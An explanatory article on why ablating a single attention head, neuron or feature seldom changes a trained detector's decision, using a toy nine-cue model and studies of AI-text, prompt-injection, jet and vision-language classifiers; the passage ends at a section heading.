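# Redundancy in learned neural detectors: when no single attention head or feature is necessary for the decision

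## What does it mean that no single part is necessary?

A detector is a trained classifier that scores an input for the presence of some property, such as machine authorship in an essay or a tumour in an X-ray. A threshold turns the score into a decision. Many detectors are neural networks, or small classifiers that take a neural network's internal activity as input. A common way to study a detector is to delete part of it and see whether the decision changes. Very often it doesn't. The usual explanation is redundancy, which means that several parts carry overlapping evidence, so the detector can lose some of them and still reach the same decision.

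That explanation is often right, but an unchanged decision alone doesn't establish it. Several different arrangements inside the network would give the same result, including one in which the deleted part never did anything. Telling them apart takes some vocabulary and a little arithmetic.

### Scores, margins and the parts of a transformer

A detector's margin is the distance between its score and its threshold. When a language model chooses between two answers, the margin is the gap between their scores. Deleting a part changes a decision only if it pushes the score across the threshold, so a part can contribute a lot to the score even if deleting it never changes the decision.

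A component is any part of a network on which a researcher can intervene. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, the components are easy to list. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers for each one, the residual stream, which it updates layer by layer. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each token separately. Neither overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, and so Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the residual stream as a running sum. For a network of twelve layers it comes to

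h = h₀ + Attn₁ + MLP₁ + Attn₂ + MLP₂ + … + Attn₁₂ + MLP₁₂

where h₀ represents the input tokens and each Attn term is itself the sum of that layer's heads. (The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step.)

Suppose a linear classifier takes the dot product of the final vector h with a fixed weight vector w and adds a constant. Its score is then also a sum, with one number from each component (w·Attn₁, w·MLP₁ and so on), so this kind of detector adds up pieces of evidence. But later layers take the output of earlier layers as input, so deleting a head in layer 3 also changes what every later layer computes.

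A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to read a property from a network's activations. Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, built a detector of AI-written text this way. They kept the weights of BERT, an older language model, fixed and trained a logistic regression on 9,216 numbers per text, 768 from each of twelve layers. They call each of these numbers a neuron. Other researchers use the word only for the units inside an MLP layer, of which BERT has 3,072 per layer, so a claim that no neuron is necessary could refer to either group. A feature is a direction or learned unit in the activations that responds to some property of the input, and it need not line up with any neuron. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few units from a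 large dictionary. Blicharz and Grunwald describe their detector's signal as "easy to inject, hard to erase", which is roughly how redundancy looks in practice.

### Ablation, patching and two definitions with blanks in them

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with zero, its average over a dataset, or its value on another input. Patching replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. The two overlap, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) treats zero and mean ablation as varieties of patching. It puts more emphasis on the direction of the copy. Copying an activation from a corrupted input into a run on a clean one tests whether the clean activation was "necessary to maintain" the behaviour. Copying from clean to corrupted tests whether the clean activation is "sufficient to restore"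 the behaviour, which neither implies that it is necessary nor follows from it.

A component or set of components is necessary if its removal changes the decision, or lowers accuracy by a stated amount. It is sufficient if it can produce the decision under stated conditions for the rest of the network. Each definition has a blank that the researcher must fill in, and Barez and colleagues fill it with ratios. If M is some measure of performance, averaged over inputs, then

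necessity of a set = 1 − (M with the set ablated) / (M of the intact network)

sufficiency of a set = (M with everything outside the set ablated) / (M of the intact network)

Both ratios measure importance, or how much a component contributes. Any such measure depends on the choice of M and on the state of the other components. The strength of this dependence is easiest to see in a detector small enough to compute by hand.

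### Nine weak cues

Suppose the true class is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each of nine cues equals the class plus independent normal noise with standard deviation 1. The detector adds the cues and answers +1 if the total is above zero.

On an input of class +1, the total has mean 9. The variances of the independent noise terms add, so the total has standard deviation √9 = 3, and the detector errs when noise pushes the total more than three standard deviations below its mean. By symmetry, the error rate is the same for the other class. With n cues, the mean is n and the standard deviation is √n, so the accuracy is Φ(n/√n) = Φ(√n), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

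| Cues left | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 9 | 99.87% |
| 8 | 99.77% |
| 7 | 99.59% |
| 5 | 98.73% |
| 3 | 95.84% |
| 1 | 84.13% |
| 0 | 50% |

*An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) uses two cues with these same class centres and noise to show that seemingly redundant variables can help each other. Averaging n such cues keeps the class centres 2 apart and divides the noise by √n.

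Each of the nine cues alone gives the right answer 84.1% of the time, and the detector weights them equally, which is the best possible weighting. Yet removing any one lowers accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, so none is necessary unless the threshold for necessity is set below that.

The importance of a cue depends heavily on the measure. With accuracy as M, one cue has a necessity of 0.001 and a sufficiency of 0.84. With the score as M (counted as positive when it points to the true class), the same cue has a necessity and sufficiency of 1/9, or about 0.11. Accuracy also overstates the sufficiency of small sets, because an empty set of cues, which can only guess, still has a sufficiency of 0.50.

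The effect of an ablation also depends on the replacement value. Suppose every cue is shifted up by 1, so that the classes sit at 0 and 2, and the threshold moves from 0 to 9. Accuracy is still 99.87%. Replacing four cues with their average, 1, gives 98.73% accuracy, the same as using the other five alone. Replacing them with zero lowers the mean total for class +1 to 10, barely above the threshold, and overall accuracy falls to 83.6%. A researcher who used zeros would conclude that the four cues were vital, although most of the drop came from the zeros lowering the total. Trained networks can produce the same kind of conflict. In an experiment on language models in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), zero ablation and resampling (using a value from another input) disagreed completely about the same neurons.

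### Necessary for which decision?

Consider an input of class +1 on which the nine cues have the values 1.3, 0.2, 2.1, 0.8, 1.6, −0.4, 1.0, 1.9 and 0.5. The total is 9.0, and without the largest cue it is still 6.9. Flipping the decision by deleting cues, largest first, would require removing seven of the nine.

On another input of the same class, the cues are 0.9, −0.6, 1.2, −1.1, 0.4, 0.3, −0.8, 0.7 and −0.5, and the total is 0.5. Three cues are each necessary here, because deleting the 0.9, the 1.2 or the 0.7 flips the answer. These cues are no larger than the ones on the easy input and have the same weights, but the margin is smaller.

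*Characterize Then Distill* (2026), which studies attention heads in a language model that reads patients' notes, defines the necessity of a set of heads as the margin lost when the set is ablated, divided by the clean margin. The decision flips when necessity exceeds 1. By this measure, the cue of 2.1 has a necessity of 0.23 on the easy input, while the cue of 1.2 has a necessity of 2.4 on the close one.

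Average accuracy obscures how often a single part is necessary, partly because removing a part also corrects some errors. Removing one particular cue from the nine-cue detector makes about 135 correct decisions wrong and about 36 wrong decisions correct per 100,000 inputs, but the change in accuracy reflects only the difference, 99. Still, individual cues are rarely necessary in this detector. A given cue is necessary for the decision on about 0.17% of inputs, so at most 1.5% of inputs have any individually necessary cue.

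### Necessary alone or necessary together?

The full set of nine cues is necessary by any definition, since removing it reduces the detector to chance. Any set of eight is also necessary if a loss of 15.7 points counts. Adding up the losses from single deletions doesn't predict these joint losses. Removing each cue separately loses 0.1 points, for a total of 0.9, but removing all nine together loses 49.9. The cues' contributions to the detector's score do add up, with each cue contributing one ninth. The discrepancy appears only when a threshold turns the score into a decision and the effect is measured as percentage correct.

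In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) consider two heads that do the same job. Removing either one has a small effect, which suggests that it is unimportant, but removing both has a large effect. Kadem and Zheng argue that importance emerges from how components interact rather than belonging to a single head.

A set can also be a direction shared by many units, which is the natural thing to delete when the signal for one feature runs through all of them. In the language model of *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), ablating a single readable unit changed the next-token predictions by less than 0.001 nats, a negligible amount. The paper calls this "redundancy, not irrelevance" and recommends ablating the feature's direction, since that removes the feature from all its carriers at once.

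Informative parts can therefore be unnecessary. A part can also be necessary even though it carries no information about the class by itself. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) describe two binary neurons, each statistically independent of the class. The class is the exclusive-or of the two, so it is one class when the neurons differ and the other when they agree. Both neurons are necessary because removing one makes the other useless.

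### Four arrangements that look alike

In the nine-cue detector, many parts each add a little. Deleting one makes the detector slightly worse, but a test on a few thousand inputs could easily miss the difference.

If nine parts instead all carry the same cue, noise included, their total is nine times that cue and has the same sign, so accuracy is 84.1% with nine parts or with one. Guyon and Elisseeff call cues "truly redundant" only when they are perfectly correlated like this. Real evidence probably lies somewhere between independent cues and exact copies. If the noise in any two cues has correlation ρ, then n cues are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, nine cues are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones and give an accuracy of 91.0%. Adding more such cues can never raise accuracy above 92.1%, the figure for two independent cues. Deleting one of the nine lowers accuracy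 by a little over a tenth of a percentage point, about as much as when the cues are independent, so a single deletion gives almost no indication of how much the parts duplicate one another.

Older terms from John, Kohavi and Pfleger's *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem* (1994) do mark the difference. An input variable is strongly relevant if its value changes the probability of the class even when all the other variables are known. It is weakly relevant if its value changes that probability only when some subset of the others is known, but not all of them. In their example, the class is the exclusive-or of X₁ and X₂, while X₄ is always the opposite of X₂, and X₅ of X₃. X₁ is strongly relevant, X₂ and X₄ are weakly relevant because either can replace the other, and X₃ and X₅ are irrelevant. By these definitions, each copy of a cue is weakly relevant and each independent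 cue is strongly relevant. John and colleagues describe strongly relevant variables as indispensable, meaning that removing one reduces accuracy. In the nine-cue detector the reduction is only 0.1 points, so a cue can be indispensable in this sense and still contribute very little.

A backup is a component that matters little in the intact network but matters more when another component is removed. Suppose a main part passes on one cue, and a second part has its own independent cue but outputs nothing unless the main part's output is missing. Accuracy is 84.1% with both parts, 84.1% with either one removed, and 50% with both removed. Heimersheim and Nanda compare such pairs to an OR-gate, where either input is enough. Two independent cues that are each right 84.1% of the time disagree on 27% of inputs, so deleting the main part changes more than a quarter of the decisions even though average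 accuracy stays the same. Backups in trained networks are less clear-cut, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) points out that a single deletion cannot distinguish a component that switches on after a loss from one that responds in proportion to it.

Finally, the part may be irrelevant to the decision. Its output may be constant or vary independently of the class. It may also carry good evidence that the detector does not use. If the nine-cue detector had a tenth cue with a weight of zero, a probe on that cue would be right 84.1% of the time, but deleting the cue would never change the decision. For this reason, Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, treats what a probe can read from an attention head as a different kind of evidence from what the model loses without the head.

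| Arrangement | Part deleted | Accuracy before and after | Decisions changed | Part's share of the intact score | Accuracy with that part alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine independent cues | any one | 99.87%, 99.77% | 0.17% | one ninth on average | 84.1% |
| Nine copies of one cue | any one | 84.1%, 84.1% | none | one ninth | 84.1% |
| Main part and backup | main part | 84.1%, 84.1% | 27% | all of it | 84.1% |
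| Main part and backup | backup | 84.1%, 84.1% | none | none | 84.1% |
| Nine cues and an ignored tenth | the tenth | 99.87%, 99.87% | none | none | 50% |

The accuracy column, which most ablation studies report, barely differs between the rows. The other columns distinguish them better, but each needs a further experiment. Amjad and colleagues faced this problem in a small network that classifies pictures of clothing, where they could ablate 50 of the 100 neurons in one layer with negligible effect. They ruled out inactive and irrelevant neurons by checking that the layer's outputs varied from input to input and carried information about the class. A cue that the network ignores would pass both checks. Their joint ablations provide stronger evidence, because accuracy fell when they removed the layer's most informative neurons together, and it would not have fallen if the network had ignored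 those neurons.

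## What happens when parts of trained detectors are removed?

Two papers from May 2019 showed that trained transformers can lose many of their attention heads and keep working. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) replaced the output of one head at a time with zeros. Their first model translates English into French, and its encoder, the half that reads the English sentence, has six layers of 16 heads. Removing a head made a statistically significant difference to BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one, for only 8 of these 96 heads. Four of the eight removals improved the score. At the significance level used, about one of the 96 removals would appear significant by chance.

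To test joint deletions, Michel and colleagues ranked all the heads by how sensitive the model's loss was to each, then deleted them a tenth at a time. More than nine in ten of the translation encoder's heads were individually dispensable, but the translation model as a whole could lose only about 20% of its heads together without noticeable harm. A version of BERT fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another could lose 40%, and one fine-tuned to classify sentiment could lose up to 60%. The translation and sentence-pair models deteriorated sharply when more than this was removed.

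Some layers also mattered much more than others. In the translation model, keeping only the best head in the decoder's last layer of attention to the English sentence lowered BLEU by 13.56 points from 36.05. Doing the same in any one layer of the sentence-pair BERT lowered accuracy by less than one point.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed a larger share, but by a different procedure. They attached a gate to each of the 48 encoder heads of an English–Russian translation model and continued training with a penalty on open gates, which gradually shut off the heads the model could do without. Pruning 38 of the 48 heads lowered BLEU by 0.15 on one dataset, and pruning 44 lowered it by 0.25 on a corpus of film subtitles. The encoder's weights kept changing during pruning, so the remaining heads could take over work from the closed ones. The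 result therefore shows how few heads the task needs after some retraining, rather than how many a finished network can lose.

These figures have changed in later summaries. In their review, Kadem and Zheng write that the first paper showed that 70–90% of BERT's heads are removable, and that the second kept 92% of performance with 17% of the heads. Neither claim matches the original results. They also rank heads that attend to neighbouring words among the least important in the translation model, whereas Voita and colleagues found that such heads were among the last to be removed.

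### An AI-text detector that reads a frozen BERT

Blicharz and Grunwald set out to explain a detector, which was not the aim of either 2019 paper. They studied the logistic regression on 9,216 BERT neurons. Their texts come from RAID, a public benchmark of human and machine writing, and range from news and Wikipedia articles to Reddit posts. They built a separate detector for each of six text generators, using 7,500 texts per generator, half of them human. Two of the generators, GPT-2 and MPT-30B, are base models, trained only to continue text. The other four (GPT-4, LLaMA-2-Chat, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Cohere's Command) were also trained to follow instructions.

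The method uses two probes with the same inputs. The first selects neurons using an L1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of the absolute weights and so drives most of them to exactly zero. The neurons that keep non-zero weights are selected. The second probe uses all 9,216 neurons and makes the decisions that the experiments measure. Its L2 penalty penalizes squared weights and so favours many small weights over a few large ones. The experiments therefore test how much the second probe depends on neurons selected by the first.

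Blicharz and Grunwald repeated this 15 times per generator with different splits of the data. Each run selected between 53 and 92 neurons. For each generator, between 45 and 62 neurons were selected in at least 12 of the 15 runs. These neurons form the stable set, which is less than 1% of the total.

They then trained a new probe on the stable neurons alone. In another test, they kept the original L2 probe and set every neuron outside the stable set to its average. For patching, they replaced the values of a run's selected neurons in a human text with those from an AI text of the same kind (for example, both news articles) and counted how often the verdict flipped to AI. They also did this in reverse. Finally, they set the selected neurons to their averages and measured the loss of accuracy.

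| Generator | Accuracy, all neurons | New probe, stable neurons only | Original probe, all others averaged | Human texts flipped to AI | AI texts flipped to human | Accuracy lost without selected neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98.8% | 97.2% | 96.8% | 1.23% | 0.65% | 0.03 points |
| GPT-2 | 95.9% | 91.3% | 87.7% | 3.13% | 2.41% | 0.11 points |
| MPT-30B | 97.2% | 94.4% | 89.7% | 1.52% | 1.36% | 0.05 points |
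| Mistral | 97.1% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 1.73% | 1.35% | 0.10 points |
| LLaMA | 98.6% | 96.0% | 94.9% | 1.07% | 0.92% | 0.11 points |
| Cohere | 90.5% | 86.5% | 82.1% | 8.15% | 5.74% | 1.06 points |

(The fourth column comes from subtracting the paper's reported gaps from the third.)

A few dozen neurons are thus enough for most of the accuracy, yet removing them barely affects the detector for five of the six generators. All of these interventions change only the probe's inputs, after BERT has finished its computation, so no later layer can respond to the loss. The detector is a weighted sum, like the nine-cue detector, but with 9,216 cues of unequal weight and overlapping noise. Its robustness comes entirely from evidence already present in the other neurons.

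### Easy to inject, hard to erase?

The first half of that phrase fits the patching results poorly. When the selected neurons were given values from an AI text, between 92% and 99% of human texts kept their label. Blicharz and Grunwald reply that the patch edits under 1% of the neurons, so the informative comparison is with random sets of the same size. Patching the selected neurons flips 10 to 16 times as many human texts as patching random ones, and 7 to 12 times as many AI texts. That is good evidence that the selected neurons carry far more of the signal than average neurons, but the absolute effect is small, since the sixteenfold difference is between flip rates of 0.08% and 1.23%.

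One of their worked examples shows a successful patch. The target is a human-written news article that the Cohere detector gave a 0.7% probability of being AI-written. Swapping in 62 values from a Cohere-written article raised the probability to 65.4%. In log-odds, the scale on which the probe adds up its evidence, this is a large increase, from about −5.0 to +0.6. But the same round of swaps flipped only 47 of 750 human texts.

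Flip rates are low even though the same L2 probe is 82% to 97% accurate using only the stable neurons (fourth column of the table). The results differ because averaging the other neurons removes their evidence, while in the patching experiment they keep their values from a human text, and the injected evidence has to outweigh more than 9,000 of them. The selected neurons are therefore enough for the decision when the rest are neutral, but usually not when the rest favour the other class.

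No small group of neurons within the selected set accounts for most of the flips either. For Cohere, patching only the top-ranked neuron flips 0.13% of human texts, patching ten flips 0.99%, patching fifty flips 5.43%, and patching the whole set flips 8.15%. The rate is about 0.1 percentage points per neuron at each size.

The evidence for "hard to erase" is better, with two reservations. An L1 penalty tends to keep one neuron from a group of near-duplicates and discard the others, since a second copy adds to the penalty without adding much information. Removing the selected neurons then leaves their near-duplicates in place. This makes the ablation a weak test of whether the signal can be erased at all, and a larger set chosen differently does more damage. When Blicharz and Grunwald instead picked every neuron that separated the classes well on its own, they got 784 neurons for MPT-30B,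 and removing them cost 6.90 points. For GPT-4, LLaMA and Mistral, sets of 238 to 491 neurons cost between 0.52 and 1.02 points. (The paper at one point describes this test the other way round, with the chosen neurons kept and the rest removed. But its figures for the L1-selected sets are the same as in the direct ablation, so the description is probably a slip.)

The effects of injecting and erasing are also hard to compare, because a flip rate counts every decision that changes in one direction, while a change in accuracy is a net figure. Flipping 1.23% of texts and losing 0.03 points of accuracy are therefore not on the same scale. The two patching directions can be compared directly, and the difference between them is modest, with human texts flipping 1.1 to 1.9 times as often as AI texts. Changing fewer than a hundred neurons rarely flips this detector's decision in either direction.

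Cohere stands out in every column. Blicharz and Grunwald interpret its 1.06-point loss as a sign that the signal is partly localised in the selected neurons. Small margins could also explain much of the loss. The Cohere detector is the least accurate of the six, which suggests that many of its texts lie near the threshold, and patching random neurons flips more texts for Cohere (0.79%) than for any other generator (0.08% to 0.32%). Patching the selected neurons flips about 10 times as many texts as patching random ones, a ratio no higher than for the other generators.

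### Do the same neurons work for other generators?

Blicharz and Grunwald tested whether the stable neurons reflect quirks of particular generators or also work on text from others. They grouped all 11 RAID generators into five families and, for each family, selected neurons and trained a probe using only the other four. With 91 to 125 neurons, accuracy on the unseen family ranged from 76.3% for Cohere to 93.7% for LLaMA. A probe with all 9,216 neurons scored between 88.6% and 99.7% on the same test. The paper reports that the small sets retain 86–94% of the full probe's accuracy, but guessing would score 50% if the classes are balanced. Counting only accuracy above 50%, the small sets retain between 68% and 88%.

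The neurons differ considerably between generators. The stable sets for GPT-4 and GPT-2 have no neurons in common, and the average overlap between two sets is about 7% of their combined members, though this is about 24 times the overlap expected by chance. The sets for the four instruction-trained generators have 30–36% of their neurons in BERT's last layer, compared with at most 14% for the two base models. This difference may not generalise, because only two base models were tested. The variation between generators makes it hard to speak of a single set of neurons that detects AI text, even within one frozen network.

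### Two classifiers with dominant heads

Unlike the probe on frozen BERT, a fine-tuned detector includes the network's own attention heads. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) examined a public classifier of this kind, built on the BERT-like model DeBERTa. It screens prompts for injection attacks, in which someone hides instructions in a language model's input to hijack the model. They scored each head's influence by multiplying how far its output points towards one of the two classes by how much the head and its layer contribute to the residual stream. A few heads, mostly in the last two of the twelve layers, dominated the scores.

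Removing the six dominant heads lowered F1 by only 0.007 to 0.015, from about 0.91. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real. Bouger and colleagues chose the six heads by the full score or by one of its components, separately for detected attacks and for correctly passed prompts. The test set had 30,000 prompts, a third of them attacks. Under the most damaging choice of heads, the detector lost 273 of the attacks it had detected, but also 47 false alarms.

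Bouger and colleagues suggest that the network is redundant, perhaps because it is larger than the task requires, but leave the idea for later work. The scoring method could also explain the result. It measures only a head's direct effect on the output, not its effect through later layers, so the six "dominant" heads may not be the six whose removal would hurt most. The experiment also has no random heads for comparison. It shows that a head with a high influence score isn't always necessary, but not whether other heads supply the same evidence.

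In a much smaller classifier, by contrast, most individual heads appear at first to matter. Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a transformer with 16 attention heads to decide whether a jet, a spray of particles from a collision in a particle accelerator, began with a top quark or with a lighter quark or gluon. They set each head to zero in turn, in five separately trained copies of the model. This had a statistically significant effect for 12 of the 16 heads. Zeroing either of the two strongest heads lowered the log-odds in favour of "top quark" by about 1.5 on average.

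This finding is about scores and doesn't show that 12 heads are necessary. Because the five copies agree closely, even a shift of little more than 0.1 in the log-odds counts as significant. Rai and Ganguly also averaged the shift over top-quark jets only. If zeroing a head lowers the scores of both kinds of jet equally, the drop still counts as a loss by this measure, even though the classifier separates the jets as well as before.

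Rai and Ganguly's later tests again show redundancy, this time measured by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen top-quark jet scores higher than a randomly chosen background jet. The full model has an AUC of 0.979. With only the strongest of its 16 heads left on, it keeps 88.6% of that, or about 0.87, where chance is 0.5. With only the six heads that have the largest single effects, it reaches 0.953. Of 200 random sets of six heads, 8 did at least as well. It still matters which heads are left, because although the random sets averaged 0.869, about the same as the strongest head alone, some exceeded 0.93 and others fell below 0.65.

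Part of the reason may be that the attention heads contribute less than expected. A new linear classifier trained on the average of the model's particle vectors before any attention had an AUC of 0.918. After the first attention layer, the AUC was 0.971. The remaining layers could add very little, at least for a linear classifier.

### Choosing between what is seen and what is known

The clearest cases of a few heads determining a decision come from generative models. These models aren't dedicated detectors, but their choices between two answers also have margins.

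In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) showed vision-language models pictures of everyday objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. One prompt asked what colour the strawberry in the picture was, and the other asked what colour a strawberry usually is. To answer the second, a model has to prioritise its stored knowledge over the picture. The models often failed, and the analysis covers only the objects for which a model got both questions right, between 73 and 212 of the 467 depending on the model.

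Lietzow and colleagues patched activations between the two prompts to identify a small group of heads in each model that push the answer towards the source the prompt requires. They then set these heads to zero at the position where the model produces its answer, first one at a time and then all together.

| Model | Heads in total | Heads in the group | "Usual colour" answers flipped by the whole group | Flipped by the strongest single head |
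|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 3B | 576 | 9 | 84.9% | 41.1% |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 784 | 21 | 68.4% | 9.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 1,024 | 24 | 75.0% | 26.2% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 208 | 8 | 95.9% | 58.7% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 672 | 12 | 88.7% | 18.1% |

In every model, a group of between 8 and 24 heads is necessary for most of the answers about the usual colour, but the models differ in how much any single head matters. In Qwen-VL 7B, 85.5% of the answers that flipped when the group was deleted could not be flipped by deleting any single head. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%, and one head in layer 15 accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. An auditor who deleted heads one at a time would therefore find an important head in PaliGemma but almost nothing in Qwen-VL.

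The heads whose individual removal did not change the answer still contributed to it. Removing one reduced the margin of the usual-colour answer by 0.2 to 1.7 points in the model's logits, the raw scores it uses to choose words. The nine-cue detector behaves the same way on an easy input. Lietzow and colleagues refer to compensation, but these figures could arise without the remaining heads changing what they do.

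Lietzow and colleagues also tested the group on a second set of pictures, with conflicts other than colour, such as a snowman in a desert. They searched for the heads again from scratch and found most of the same ones, including all 12 in PaliGemma 10B. Deleting the new groups flipped a smaller share of the answers, between 38% and 59%. These percentages are rough because each model had only 17 to 33 usable pictures.

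### Forty heads out of 1,600

*Characterize Then Distill* reports a similar result on a larger scale. It studies Qwen3-14B, a language model with 1,600 attention heads, as the model assigns diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. The model's prompt lists 5,651 codes, and the model writes each code it assigns one character at a time. The first letter stands for a broad clinical area, so writing it is a decision among about two dozen options. The study examines the model's choices whether or not they are right, and many are wrong, with an F1 of only 0.17 against the reference codes.

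The paper replaces each head's output with its average over the document and measures how much of the margin disappears. It ranks heads by this amount minus the head's effect at positions that involve no decision. It then deletes sets of heads from the top of the ranking, from the bottom, and at random. The table shows the median share of the margin that each deletion removes for the first letter of a code. A value above 1 means the decision flips, and a negative value means the deletion strengthened it.

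| Heads deleted | Top of the ranking | Random | Bottom of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.00 | −0.15 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.00 | −0.36 |
| 40 | 1.24 | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 1.60 | 0.09 | 1.57 |

Deleting eight heads, half a percent of the total, removes most of the margin but usually doesn't change the choice, while deleting forty does. Results are similar for the later characters of a code, where deleting eight heads removes 0.78 of the margin and deleting forty removes 1.61. Deletions have less effect on a third kind of decision, in which the model distinguishes a code from a similar one it mentioned earlier. Deleting forty heads removes 0.86 of that margin, and deleting a hundred removes only 0.89.

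Deleting the bottom hundred heads removes almost as much of the margin as deleting the top hundred, as the last column of the table shows. The bottom of the ranking includes heads with large effects everywhere, and deleting enough of those damages the decision along with everything else. When the heads are instead copied into another patient's document, the top hundred restore 0.96 of the original choice, while the bottom hundred push against it. A large set of heads can therefore be necessary without carrying the decision, and in *Characterize Then Distill* the transplant is better evidence than the deletion that the top hundred carry it.

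### Why are some decisions concentrated?

The results differ between these systems partly because the researchers measured different things. Removing some individual heads clearly changed scores or margins in the jet classifier and the vision-language models, while accuracy and F1 barely changed in the two text detectors. Removing nearly any neuron from the AI-text detector would presumably change its score slightly, because the score is a weighted sum and hardly any of the weights will be exactly zero.

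The results also depend on how the parts were chosen. The deletions that overturned decisions removed heads that earlier interventions had linked to those same decisions. For the AI-text detector, the neurons were selected with a sparse classifier, which probably left out their near-duplicates. For the prompt-injection detector, the heads were selected with a formula, without testing any deletions. Ranking parts by the effect of deleting them might reveal a more damaging set in either detector, so the small losses don't prove that no small set is necessary.

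The parts also differ in size. One head in the jet classifier is a sixteenth of all its heads, while one neuron in the AI-text detector is about a hundredth of a percent of its input. Comparing similar fractions of each system is fairer, but the systems still differ. Removing 2.5% of the heads of the clinical model, or between 1.6% and 3.8% of those of the vision-language models, overturns most of the decisions in question. Removing 2.6% of the neurons, each informative on its own, from the AI-text detector for Mistral lowers its accuracy by half a percentage point.

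Part of that remaining difference may come from what the decision requires. A property such as machine authorship leaves traces all over a text, and BERT's activations reflect many of them whether or not anyone trains a detector. Choosing the colour that strawberries usually have is a narrower task, in which specific information has to reach one position and override a competing answer. The best evidence for this comes from comparing two kinds of answer in the same network. In the experiments by Lietzow and colleagues, the deletions that flipped 68–96% of the usual-colour answers flipped only 0.8–7.5% of the answers about the colour in the picture. The first heads had been selected by switching the prompt and might have been the wrong ones for reading colours off an image, so Lietzow and colleagues made a second selection by switching the image. Deleting the new heads flipped 1.8–40.6% of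 the answers about the picture, still well short of the original effect. The translation model of Michel and colleagues is consistent with the same idea, since its most fragile layer was one that carries information from the English sentence to the French output.

In both model families that the vision-language study tested at two sizes, the strongest single head matters much less in the larger model: 9.4% against 41.1% in Qwen-VL, and 18.1% against 58.7% in PaliGemma. The same is true of the heads selected by switching the image, at 9.0% against 40.6% in Qwen-VL and 1.8% against 17.4% in PaliGemma. The larger models also answered the usual-colour question correctly more often when the picture conflicted with the usual colour. Their correct answers may therefore have had bigger margins, which could explain the difference even if larger models don't spread their decisions more widely.

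## Why does training spread evidence over many parts?

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, a number that grows as the outputs get worse. An ordinary loss contains no term for redundancy, yet trained networks are often very redundant. There are several possible reasons, and researchers have tested some of them by changing how they train a network.

### Weak evidence is still worth using

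The nine-cue detector gave its cues equal weights because they were equally good. Suppose instead that cue j has mean μⱼ for class +1 and −μⱼ for class −1, with independent normal noise of standard deviation σⱼ. If the detector gives this cue a weight of wⱼ, then for class +1 the total has mean Σwⱼμⱼ and variance Σwⱼ²σⱼ². Accuracy depends on the mean divided by the standard deviation, which is largest when each wⱼ is proportional to μⱼ/σⱼ². The accuracy is then

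Φ(√(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²)), where dⱼ = μⱼ/σⱼ

Any cue with some signal gets a non-zero weight and raises accuracy. For example, one strong cue with d = 2 is right 97.7% of the time alone, and ten weak cues with d = 0.5 are each right 69.1% of the time. Together, the eleven cues are right 99.5% of the time. Deleting one weak cue lowers accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, and the ten weak cues alone are still right 94.3% of the time. Logistic regression converges to these weights with enough data, so a detector that simply minimises its loss will use many parts that it hardly needs.

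This argument requires each cue to have some noise of its own. If the cues are exact copies, the loss is the same however the detector divides the weight among them. A penalty on the weights then often determines the division. Practitioners add such penalties to limit overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in its training data.

### How two penalties treat copies

Suppose a detector reads n identical copies of a cue and needs a total weight of c on them. For any division of c, the L2 penalty equals

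Σwᵢ² = c²/n + Σ(wᵢ − c/n)²

The first term is fixed, and the second is zero only if every copy gets weight c/n. Putting all the weight on one copy gives a penalty of c², while spreading it evenly over ten gives c²/10. With equal weights, deleting one of the n copies removes only 1/n of the cue's contribution to the score. Because the same total weight incurs a smaller penalty when spread over more copies, an L2-penalised detector will also rely more on whichever of two equally good cues has more copies.

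When a total weight c is divided among identical copies of a feature, the L1 penalty, Σ|wᵢ|, equals |c| as long as no weight has the opposite sign to c, so giving one copy all the weight incurs the same penalty as giving ten copies a tenth each. Near-copies in real networks are never exactly tied, and under L1 a tiny difference can determine where all the weight goes. If one of two copies has values 1% larger than the other, the L1 penalty is smallest when that copy gets all the weight. The L2 penalty is smallest when the larger copy supplies 50.5% of the score and the smaller one 49.5%.

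A short list of features chosen with an L1 penalty therefore may not be the only list that works. Even a list as stable as Blicharz and Grunwald's may not be unique, because nearly every run could select the same neuron over near-duplicates that are only slightly worse.

The L2 result applies to a linear detector whose inputs already contain copies, so it doesn't explain why a deeper network would create them. Suppose a hidden unit multiplies a cue by u and passes the result on with weight v, so that it adds uv times the cue to the score. For a given product p = uv, the penalty u² + v² is smallest when |u| = |v|, where it equals 2|p|. Summed over units, this is an L1 penalty on the products, so the smallest penalty is the same whether one unit carries the whole cue or ten units share it. Weight decay, an L2 penalty on every weight in a network, may therefore give no advantage to spreading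 a cue over hidden units.

### Dropout as training under random ablation

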